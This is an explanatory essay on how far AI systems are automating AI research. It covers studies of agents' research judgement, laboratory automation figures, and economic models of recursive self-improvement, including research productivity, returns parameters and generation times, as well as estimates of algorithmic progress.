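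Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

The 51% does not mean that Opus 4.5 had matched human judgement, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly, where even a mediocre adviser might do well. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison. A fairer test would also include moments when the researcher had chosen well. The judge was also another version of Claude, which may favour suggestions that resemble its own. The test is more useful for comparing models with one another, and their results were improving.

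Agents may be better at advising on a single step than at abandoning a plan they have begun. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, researchers from Tsinghua University and other institutions let agents train other language models and recorded 1,338 attempts, according to the AI newsletter Turing Post. The agents completed 5,111 training runs and raised average benchmark scores from 10.4% to 23.0%. But they usually chose a training strategy at the start and then adjusted its details. They tested a different strategy in only about 2% of cases, even when the results suggested they should.

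The researchers tried three remedies. Giving the agents memory, useful skills and feedback improved their execution. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, for example, the average final score rose from 41.4% to 62.8%. But the agents still didn't change strategy when they needed to. When people gave them advice, they started with a different approach but then went back to small adjustments. Giving them two to eight times as much computation helped on easier tasks but made almost no difference on the hardest ones.

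These results are the best evidence that judgement can limit progress separately from knowledge or computing power. The agents knew about other training methods, since they could use them when a person suggested it. Their choice of method also depended more on the agent than on the task, whereas a researcher with good judgement would choose according to the task. Claude Code usually retrained all of a model's weights, while Codex tended to adjust only a small number of parameters.

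Results are also harder to judge when bad ones look like good ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety research includes many vaguely defined tasks whose results are difficult to check. Agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice. A laboratory would then be wrongly confident that it had solved a problem. Using more agents would not help if they all tended to make the same mistake.

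### What the laboratories report

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of the share of its research and development that AI does. The measure uses a scale of automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

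A person may still choose the task and write the prompt when AI "leads" the work, so the index mostly measures who carries it out. At level 5, AI would also identify the problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic found no work at that level. It based the index on internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings.

In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a similar division of work. The company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided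 which systems to scale up.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is consistent with people making the main decisions, but the share of text is a poor measure of how much planning matters, because a one-line decision can determine weeks of work. Supervision took more effort as tasks got longer. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

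The effect on the overall pace of research seems much smaller than these figures suggest. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, also reported no sustained doubling of the pace.

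These claims can all be true. Suppose a project takes four weeks of coding, four of waiting for experiments and two of deciding what to do. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks instead of ten, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. OpenAI similarly expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it names computing power as another limit.

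Outsiders can't check most of these figures. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic framed the questions. METR's own research had also found that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. More broadly, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary reports from companies.

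### Unfamiliar puzzles and open problems

Agents might also judge research badly because they cannot form new abstractions. On this view, they do well on familiar tasks by reusing what people have written but fail when a problem requires a concept they haven't seen.

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to test systems in unfamiliar situations. The player has to work out the rules and goal of each interactive puzzle by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, which gives the fairest comparison between models.

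Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different scaffold, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the information a model keeps during a long task. The extra 37 points came from the scaffold, so some failures that looked like a lack of abstraction were failures to keep track of what had happened.

An improvement this large in six months makes it hard to argue that language models cannot learn unfamiliar rules. But the designers made sure that every puzzle has a solution. A researcher rarely knows whether a question has a good answer, and much of research taste is guessing which questions do. The score also doesn't show whether solving one puzzle teaches a system something that makes a very different one easier, as an insight in Yudkowsky's sense would.

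Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because nobody knows the answers. Epoch AI tested AI on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the AI solved two on a fixed budget. That 3% success rate is low, but mathematicians had not solved these problems either. The rate would probably have been higher with more computation. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, took far more computation than most researchers could devote to one question.

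The number of solved problems is a poor measure of insight. Some of Erdős's problems may have stayed open because few people had worked on them, and a clever combination of known methods could be enough to solve them. Others may need an idea that opens up a new area. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, we can judge how much insight a solution contains by whether its ideas help with other problems. Solving them also doesn't test research taste, since Erdős had already decided that the questions were worth asking.

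### Whether taste is a separate barrier

In their July 2026 survey, Mingguang Chen and colleagues describe the choice of research direction as the bottleneck that keeps people in the loop. They divide it into two problems, checking whether a result is right and choosing what deserves evaluation. Better evaluators can make the first easier but do not solve the second. They also cite work on "scientific amnesia", in which a system's results improve from one research campaign to the next but it gains no lasting knowledge of how to do research.

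Anthropic considers the more optimistic possibility that research taste is one more ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire. It compares taste with explaining why a joke is funny, which models also used to do badly. On this view, the rise from 51% to 64% in choosing the next step is an early sign that models are acquiring taste. Anthropic also argues that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents could then greatly speed up research without good taste, because each researcher could direct far more work.

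But Anthropic accepts that more data and computing power might not produce the judgement of a great researcher. In that case, further progress could require a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The company thinks progress is unlikely to stall in this way, because none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving. That is reasonable evidence about those abilities, but they do not yet include choosing which problems matter.

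If taste is a skill that models can learn, they need feedback to learn it from. AI reviewers could provide some, and developers might train agents to satisfy them. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues correctly rejected the agents' two drafts, but both drafts were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues suggest training a model to predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. This would test one part of taste directly and could save a lot of computing time.

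Feedback is also slow for the most important questions. If each attempt takes half an hour of training, an agent can test at most 96 ideas one after another in 48 hours. If each test took a week, the same number would take almost two years. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues worry that slow feedback will make progress on subtle safety problems slower than progress on capabilities. It may also make research taste difficult to train, since the value of a research direction can take years to become clear.

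Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts that better agents will lead to runaway progress. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on his blog, Interconnects, he accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI. But he thinks recursive self-improvement assumes that models can keep improving themselves, that each round produces larger gains than the last, and that the loop does not lose efficiency. He expects friction to make all three assumptions fail, so that progress looks more linear than exponential.

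One source of friction is that automated research is too narrow. An agent can lower a single measure of error, but Lambert thinks the best researchers make many ideas work together and improve many measures at once. He remembers similar excitement about automatic methods for designing neural networks when he was a doctoral student, but those methods never changed his job. The study of ten alignment faults weakens his argument somewhat. Its agents had to improve several benchmarks together without damaging other abilities, and in longer runs they reduced all ten faults in the same model. But a laboratory building a leading model has many more goals, and some, such as making the model useful to people, are hard to score.

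Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *n* agents and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

If 90% of the work can be divided, ten agents make it 5.3 times as fast and 100 agents 9.2 times, but no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast. Lambert thinks the final limit will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. Copies of the same model also tend to produce the same ideas, as the sycophancy methods showed. Sharing results reduces the waste. When Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues stopped five agents from reading one another's findings, the agents' improvement fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, again in a single run.

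Lambert's remaining source of friction is organisational. Companies have limited computing power, and people will decide which projects get it. He considers this a smaller obstacle but thinks better models will not remove it. He doubts that a company would hand over billions of dollars of research computing to agents working alone.

One reader objected that better models will create better training data, especially in mathematics, where useful examples are nearly endless, and that this will outweigh the growing complexity of AI research. This is a good reply for subjects in which a computer can check the answers, but it doesn't explain how a model would learn to choose questions. Anthropic's view that progress is incremental challenges Lambert more strongly, because it implies that laboratories seldom need the kind of new idea he thinks agents will fail to supply. Even if Anthropic is right,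 research might not keep accelerating, since each advance may also become harder to find.

Lambert's argument depends on human intuition remaining scarce. If models acquire research taste, people will no longer ultimately limit how many projects can run at once, although experiments will still take time and computing power. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models. If taste improves with scale, the newer agents should recognise sooner that an approach has failed and use their remaining time to try a different one.

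## Research effort and results in human science

On Yudkowsky's account, human researchers can form general ideas, choose their problems and judge their own results, which EURISKO could not. Yet in many fields they need more and more effort to keep progress at the same pace. Economists have measured this trend, and their models of it also give a condition under which AI systems that do AI research would keep speeding themselves up.

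### How much effort each advance takes

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared results with effort in several industries. They defined research productivity as

growth rate of the result / effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, so it covers equipment as well as people. If crop yields rise by 2% a year with 1,000 researchers, and later it takes 4,000 to achieve the same 2%, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters.

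The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

For the US economy as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the results of research by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. Research effort rose about 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s while this growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41. For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, research productivity fell by roughly 5% a year on average, which halves it about every 14 years. In medicine, a given amount of research led to about a fifth as many new drugs in the mid-2010s as in 1970.

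The same decades produced the theory of computation, the transistor and the structure of DNA, all insights by Yudkowsky's definition. So a steady supply of insights does not prevent diminishing returns. The decline might have been steeper without them, but these figures can't show by how much.

### Objections to the measure

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* comment on the paper accepts that ideas are getting harder to find on this measure, but questions its use as the benchmark. Forty years of Moore's law is 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase in transistors per chip. Each new generation of chips therefore adds about a million times as many transistors as one did at the start, with 18 times the research effort. Measured by transistors added, each researcher has become about 58,000 times as productive.

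*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes the same problem in chess. Programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, but Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so their odds against a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, but percentages are more useful for studying self-improvement, because the question is whether a percentage gain in a system leads to a similar percentage gain in its research.

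Total factor productivity also has critics, because it is whatever remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital, and so includes errors in measuring either one. But most of the decline in research productivity comes from rising effort. Even if growth had not slowed since the 1930s, the 23-fold rise in effort would have cut research productivity by a factor of 23.

Another objection is that the average researcher may have become less able as the profession grew. Bloom and colleagues partly allow for this by dividing research spending by wages, so weaker researchers hired at lower pay count for less. For this objection to explain the whole decline in chip research while the original researchers stayed as productive as ever, the other 17 out of every 18 would have to contribute nothing, and it is hard to see why companies would keep paying them.

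Duplication is a more plausible partial explanation. When many people work on a problem at once, some repeat one another's work, so 18 times the effort may produce less than 18 times the progress even if ideas are as easy to find as before.

### A model of research that feeds itself

Economists separate these two effects in a model that Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, introduced in 1995. In this model,

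growth rate of *A* = constant × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *A* is the level reached, such as the efficiency of an algorithm, and *S* is the research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. With λ = 0.7, twice the effort makes growth about 1.6 times as fast, because of duplication. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth that a given effort produces.

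When people do the research, *S* depends on how many of them there are. If AI does it, *S* can grow with *A*. An algorithm that needs half as much computation lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If *S* rises in proportion to *A*, each doubling of *A* takes

2^(β − λ)

times as long as the last.

With β = 1 and λ = 0.7, the factor is 1.23. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about six and a half years. With λ = 1.2, the factor is 0.87, and the tenth doubling takes about three and a half months. Any number of doublings would then take less than eight years in total. But λ = 1.2 means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. Economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at 1 or below, in which case doublings can speed up only if β is less than λ, and so less than 1.

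The returns parameter *r* = λ/β combines the two effects. It is the number of times research output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The examples above have *r* = 0.7 and *r* = 1.2. If *S* grows in proportion to *A*, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, slows when it is below 1, and stays exponential when it is 1.

When effort and results have both grown steadily, *r* is roughly the number of times results doubled divided by the number of times effort doubled. Transistor counts doubled about 20 times in 40 years while effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so *r* was about 5 for chips. If total factor productivity in the economy as a whole grew by 1.5% a year for 75 years, it roughly tripled while effort rose 23-fold, which gives an *r* of about 0.35.

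Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold, yet *r* was far above 1, so diminishing returns would not have stopped progress from accelerating if each doubling of chip density had also doubled the research effort. Effort did not grow that fast, because chips still need people to design them. The evidence from human science therefore counts against self-sustaining progress in some fields but not in others, and much depends on how strongly results feed back into effort.

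### Estimates for AI software

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of model to AI. It measures algorithmic efficiency by how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. A 2024 estimate is that this efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers and chip supplies at leading laboratories have also grown roughly threefold a year, so the paper puts *r* at about 1.

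That is exactly the borderline, but it would decide the outcome only if research effort grew in proportion to efficiency. At present, people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply *r* by two more terms: how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and how strongly AI's capability responds to better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without growth in staff or computing power, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration".

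They measured capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the computation used in training adds about 4.5 points to this score, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

They estimate that the real effect has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which is 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56.

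A loop of this strength is too weak to sustain itself, but it could still speed up algorithmic progress considerably. If its strength stayed at 0.56, then by the formula for the self-optimising compiler, progress would eventually be 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would be from outside growth in staff and computing power alone.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress give quite different answers. The table changes only the assumed yearly gain in efficiency.

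| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (first stage of training, small models) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5 times (first stage of training, largest models) | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3 times (first stage of training, the paper's choice) | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.10 | 1.18 |

Only the highest estimate puts the loop above 1, and even that estimate assumes the fourfold gain is accurate. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. The gain is also in staff output, and staff work is only part of research effort. If labour accounts for a third of the effort, as one estimate of the cost of training models suggests, the effect falls to about 3% per point, and the loop is then well below 1 in every row. The comparison is also rough because the survey was about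 Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gain for Opus 4.8.

A long-run average can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests AI has become much more useful for research, but it also means research effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year. If algorithms have not improved correspondingly faster, *r* is lower than 1.

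In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors described its calibration as "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Most likely, the loop was too weak to sustain itself over the past two years but has been getting stronger. Outsiders can't tell from these data whether it has since become self-sustaining.

The calculation also leaves out economic feedback. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to build still more capable AI. These economic loops could make acceleration self-sustaining even if the loop through algorithms were too weak on its own. Cunningham and colleagues did not estimate a version that includes them, partly because they take longer to have an effect.

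### Spurts and easy gains

A loop that starts above 1 may later fall below it, because AI is likely to help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% as much computation, so it is about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even if that process needed no computation, training would be only twice as efficient as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI also starts to improve the other process.

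They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI systems could keep getting better at optimising code that a computer can score, while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check. The loop would then sustain itself without making AI much better at most other things.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers have observed that agents make real contributions to AI research, but only by picking the low-hanging fruit. An early burst of AI discoveries is therefore weak evidence about how long the discoveries will continue.

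### Where an insight would enter

An insight could change the growth equation in several ways, with very different consequences. It might make all research more productive, which raises the constant. Suppose λ = 0.7, β = 1 and one insight makes progress ten times as fast. Each doubling still takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so progress is back to its old pace after about 11 doublings, when *A* has risen about 2,000-fold. That would be an enormous achievement, but the loop still slows down as before.

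An insight that lowers β has a more lasting effect, because it changes how quickly later ideas become harder to find. If it cut β from 1 to 0.6, *r* would rise from 0.7 to about 1.17, and each doubling would take less time than the last. Such an insight is closer to what Yudkowsky meant, since it makes many later problems easier, but it is also a much stronger requirement than one very good idea.

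Economists estimate β from periods in which people had many insights, so its value already includes their effect. Using a historical value to predict what AI will do assumes that AI systems doing research will have insights about as often as people did for the same effort. If agents mostly adapt published methods, as they did in the study of ten alignment faults, they may run out of good ideas faster than people would. If they have more insights than people, the historical value is too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues list research taste among the things they have yet to model.

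Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a model in which an insight can also raise the ceiling on progress. He defines a reproduction number,

*R* = χ*a*/σ,

which resembles Yudkowsky's *k* but includes the growing difficulty of research. Here *a* is how strongly more capable AI increases later research productivity, χ is the share of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. When *R* is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. When it is below 1, the effect fades.

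In Burtsev's simplest version, hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing *R*, so rapid progress is not evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A loop whose *R* has just passed 1 can also be hard to notice, because its effects build up slowly at first.

The ceiling matters because research becomes much harder close to it. In one form of the model, σ = 2/(*X* − *x*), where *x* is the capability reached and *X* is the most the current approach to AI can achieve. If *X* = 1 and χ*a* stays at 3, then σ is 2 and *R* is 1.5 at the start. A third of the way to the ceiling, σ has risen to 3 and *R* has fallen to 1, so the self-amplifying period ends. If a new architecture doubles *X*, this period lasts until *x* reaches 4/3, four times as far.

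On this model, a self-improving system without new insights could improve rapidly for a while and then stall, as EURISKO did. An insight that opened a new approach could restart the process. The model does not show how often such insights occur or whether AI can produce them. Burtsev notes that existing tests of AI agents don't measure how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research, so nobody can calculate a reliable value of *R*.

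### The time each loop takes

Ord adds a condition about the generation time, which is how long researchers take to design an AI system, train it, test it and then use it to help with the next one. Models of smooth growth can miss this condition because they leave out these steps. In the smooth-growth example with λ = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years, so *A* would reach infinity by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

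If the generation time has a minimum, only finitely many rounds can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible however large the gains become. Suppose a system starts at *A* = 2, and each round adds *A*². The next four values are 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. At six months per round, reaching the last takes two years. *A* grows much faster than exponentially but is still finite at every date.

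Ord proves that a singularity requires two things. With *T*ₙ for the length of round *n*, the sum

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + …

must be finite, and the total of the improvements must grow without limit. For the sum to be finite, the rounds must get shorter quickly enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year add up to less than two years, whereas rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year add up to as long as one likes. The improvements don't even have to get bigger. Adding 1 each time is enough if the rounds shrink fast enough.

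The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case like this in 1985. If AI systems did the work behind Moore's law, and each doubling of computer speed made them think twice as fast, the doublings would take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, and speed would become infinite after four years. Diminishing returns like those of real chip research would only extend this to 4.7 years, because with *r* = 5 and λ = 1, each doubling takes 0.57 times as long as the last. A better reason to reject the prediction is that nobody can build a new generation of chips in a few seconds.

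Nuclear chain reactions also show why the time per round matters. In the reactor that Fermi's team built in 1942, 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains that this delay is why the reaction took two minutes to double. If the reactor had reached the same *k* of 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

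Ord expects every kind of AI improvement to have some minimum generation time. An AI system can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement also affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they will probably run out quickly unless the slower kinds continue.

He therefore thinks progress could go through several phases. It would begin with exponential growth at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI took over more of the work and shortened each round. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth might become exponential again at a much faster rate, then level off as the remaining improvements ran out. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also expect limits to bend any such curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity,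 but say nobody knows when this will happen to automated AI research.

Ruling out a singularity is not very reassuring, because AI that made research only ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, would still produce a decade of progress every year. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether growth will be explosive, because that depends on what happens at levels of capability nobody has reached. An estimate of *r* above 1 today would therefore be evidence of acceleration, but not a guarantee that it would last.

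### What human history shows

Yudkowsky and Hanson draw opposite conclusions from the history of human progress. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described three possibilities for an AI that uses its abilities to improve itself. One is an "intelligence fizzle", in which *k* is below 1. For example, if the return is the natural logarithm of the effort, a million units of effort gain the AI 13.8 units. Adding those to its effort raises the return by only about 0.00001.

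In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. AI would gradually take over more of the world's thinking and raise its growth rate, but no single system would matter much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the description was fair. The view is compatible with fast growth, and according to Yudkowsky, Hanson had predicted that the economy might eventually take between a month and a year to double.

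Yudkowsky argued for the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI reinvests its gains in faster hardware and better algorithms for thinking. People have never been able to do this with their brains, so he expected the AI's growth to be much faster than anything in human history. On this view, falling research productivity shows only what happens when problems get harder while the researchers stay the same.

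Hanson replies that people have been improving their own ability to make improvements for thousands of years. Writing lets them build on the work of earlier generations. Universities train researchers, markets direct money to useful inventions, and computers do calculations that no brain could manage. If what matters is a person's ability to make discoveries, all of these have raised it without changing the brain.

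The long record of population growth supports Hanson on one point, that a feedback loop can be strong without changing the brains that do the thinking. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. Growth was therefore faster than exponential, even though people did little or nothing to redesign their own brains.

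But the human loop worked by adding people, which is the kind of growth that AI could speed up most. Raising and educating a researcher takes more than 20 years, while copying an AI system takes very little time once there is a computer to run it on, so what Ord calls the generation time is far shorter. The human loop also weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, and a company that profits from AI has no similar reason to run fewer copies.

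The disagreement is partly about how strictly to define recursion, since human history has many examples of it under a broad definition. But Yudkowsky, who defines it strictly, also makes the substantive prediction that changing the thinker should raise research effort much more than giving the same thinker better tools.

### Engelbart's tools for making tools

Engelbart's laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute is a good test of this prediction, because his plan to build tools for making better tools was the kind of loop Hanson describes. He called this strategy "bootstrapping". In December 1968, he demonstrated the result, a computer system with a mouse, linked documents and remote shared editing. His team used the system to write and organise the system's own software.

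As Hanson noted, this did not make the team radically more productive, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the team spent a fifth of its time writing, filing and finding documents. Even a tool that did these jobs instantly would make the team only 1.25 times as fast. A second tool could not save the same time again. Deciding what to build and working out how to build it would take as long as before. To get a much stronger loop, the team would have needed tools that also did this part of the work.

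This supports Yudkowsky's explanation that the thinking was the bottleneck, but the later history gives some support to Hanson's view that useful tools need many small improvements from many people. Several of Engelbart's colleagues moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and over the following decades other companies turned the mouse and linked documents into products that hundreds of millions of people use, including computer designers.

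Burtsev's model allows for a loop of this kind. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 alone and gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain its own progress, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. The loop across an industry can therefore be strong even if the loop inside each team is weak. An industry-wide loop would tend to produce the gradual, widely shared growth that Hanson expected, if laboratories keep learning from one another.

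AI agents allow a clearer test of whether the bottleneck was thinking or the number of details, because they do some of the work that Engelbart's tools left to people. If it was thinking, each improvement in AI should increase research effort by more than the last, as agents take over more of the judgement. If it was the number of details, better agents should help steadily, without a sudden rise at a particular level of ability.

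Staff surveys are too unreliable to settle this. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial that measures how much research people complete with models of different ability. Giving some teams last year's model and others the newest one would come close to the test Yudkowsky proposed for chip engineers.

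## Where progress in AI algorithms has come from

Estimates of *r* depend on how quickly AI algorithms have improved, but the pace does not show what caused the improvement. If insight is the bottleneck, most of the gains should have come from a few deep ideas rather than from many small changes, more trials and more computing power. In language models, one idea, the transformer, seems to account for most of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. But its advantage over older designs became very large only because laboratories kept training bigger models.

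### The compute needed to reach a fixed score

Most studies, like the estimates of *r*, measure algorithmic progress by the compute (amount of computation) needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Researchers count compute in FLOP, which are single operations such as additions or multiplications. If an old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 10²⁰, the new method is three times as efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* multiplies this gain by the actual compute to get "effective compute". A laboratory that triples its efficiency and uses ten times as much compute has 30 times as much effective compute.

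How much progress is credited to algorithms depends on the performance target used to measure it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that an easier target would have made algorithms look less important, because old methods could have reached it with a little more compute. With a very hard target, old methods might need almost unlimited compute, so algorithms would seem to explain nearly all the progress.

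The best-known estimate for language models is the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues used for *r*. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. They assumed that better methods make each unit of size and data more effective by a constant percentage each year, and estimated that percentage from models released between 2012 and 2023.

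A newer estimate is about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share training methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same performance fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This result is fragile, since LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of about four, LLaMA 3.1 gives about 20, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

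MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each level of capability. That amount fell 16-fold a year in the median trend and about 60-fold a year in a subjectively weighted average.

These figures cover later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason, which the threefold estimate leaves out. They also measure how little compute developers need to match a model that already exists. A developer can do this by training a small model on a larger one's answers, and the figures usually omit the compute used for the larger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. This saves compute for developers who are catching up, but it doesn't help a laboratory build the first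 model of its kind.

Estimates that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists another threefold estimate, based on the falling price of using open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's own best guess, for all stages of training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold.

### One large gain and many small ones

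All these estimates of progress are based on models that developers happened to release. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead tried to reproduce that progress by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and asked which inventions were responsible.

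Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on small transformers, replacing individual modern components with older ones. These components included how the network represents word order, how it keeps its internal numbers in a stable range, and how it updates its weights. Most of the modern components improved efficiency less than twofold. With the switch to the transformer from the type of network it replaced also included, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold. But all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, presumably because some of them fix the same problems. Adding published estimates for three innovations they couldn't easily test brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times too small to explain the overall gain.

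Gundlach and colleagues then compared how two kinds of network improve with scale. Before 2017, the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A transformer compares all the words with one another directly. Both have a minimum error that no amount of training removes. The rest of the error shrank in proportion to

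*F*^(−0.093) for transformers and *F*^(−0.067) for LSTMs.

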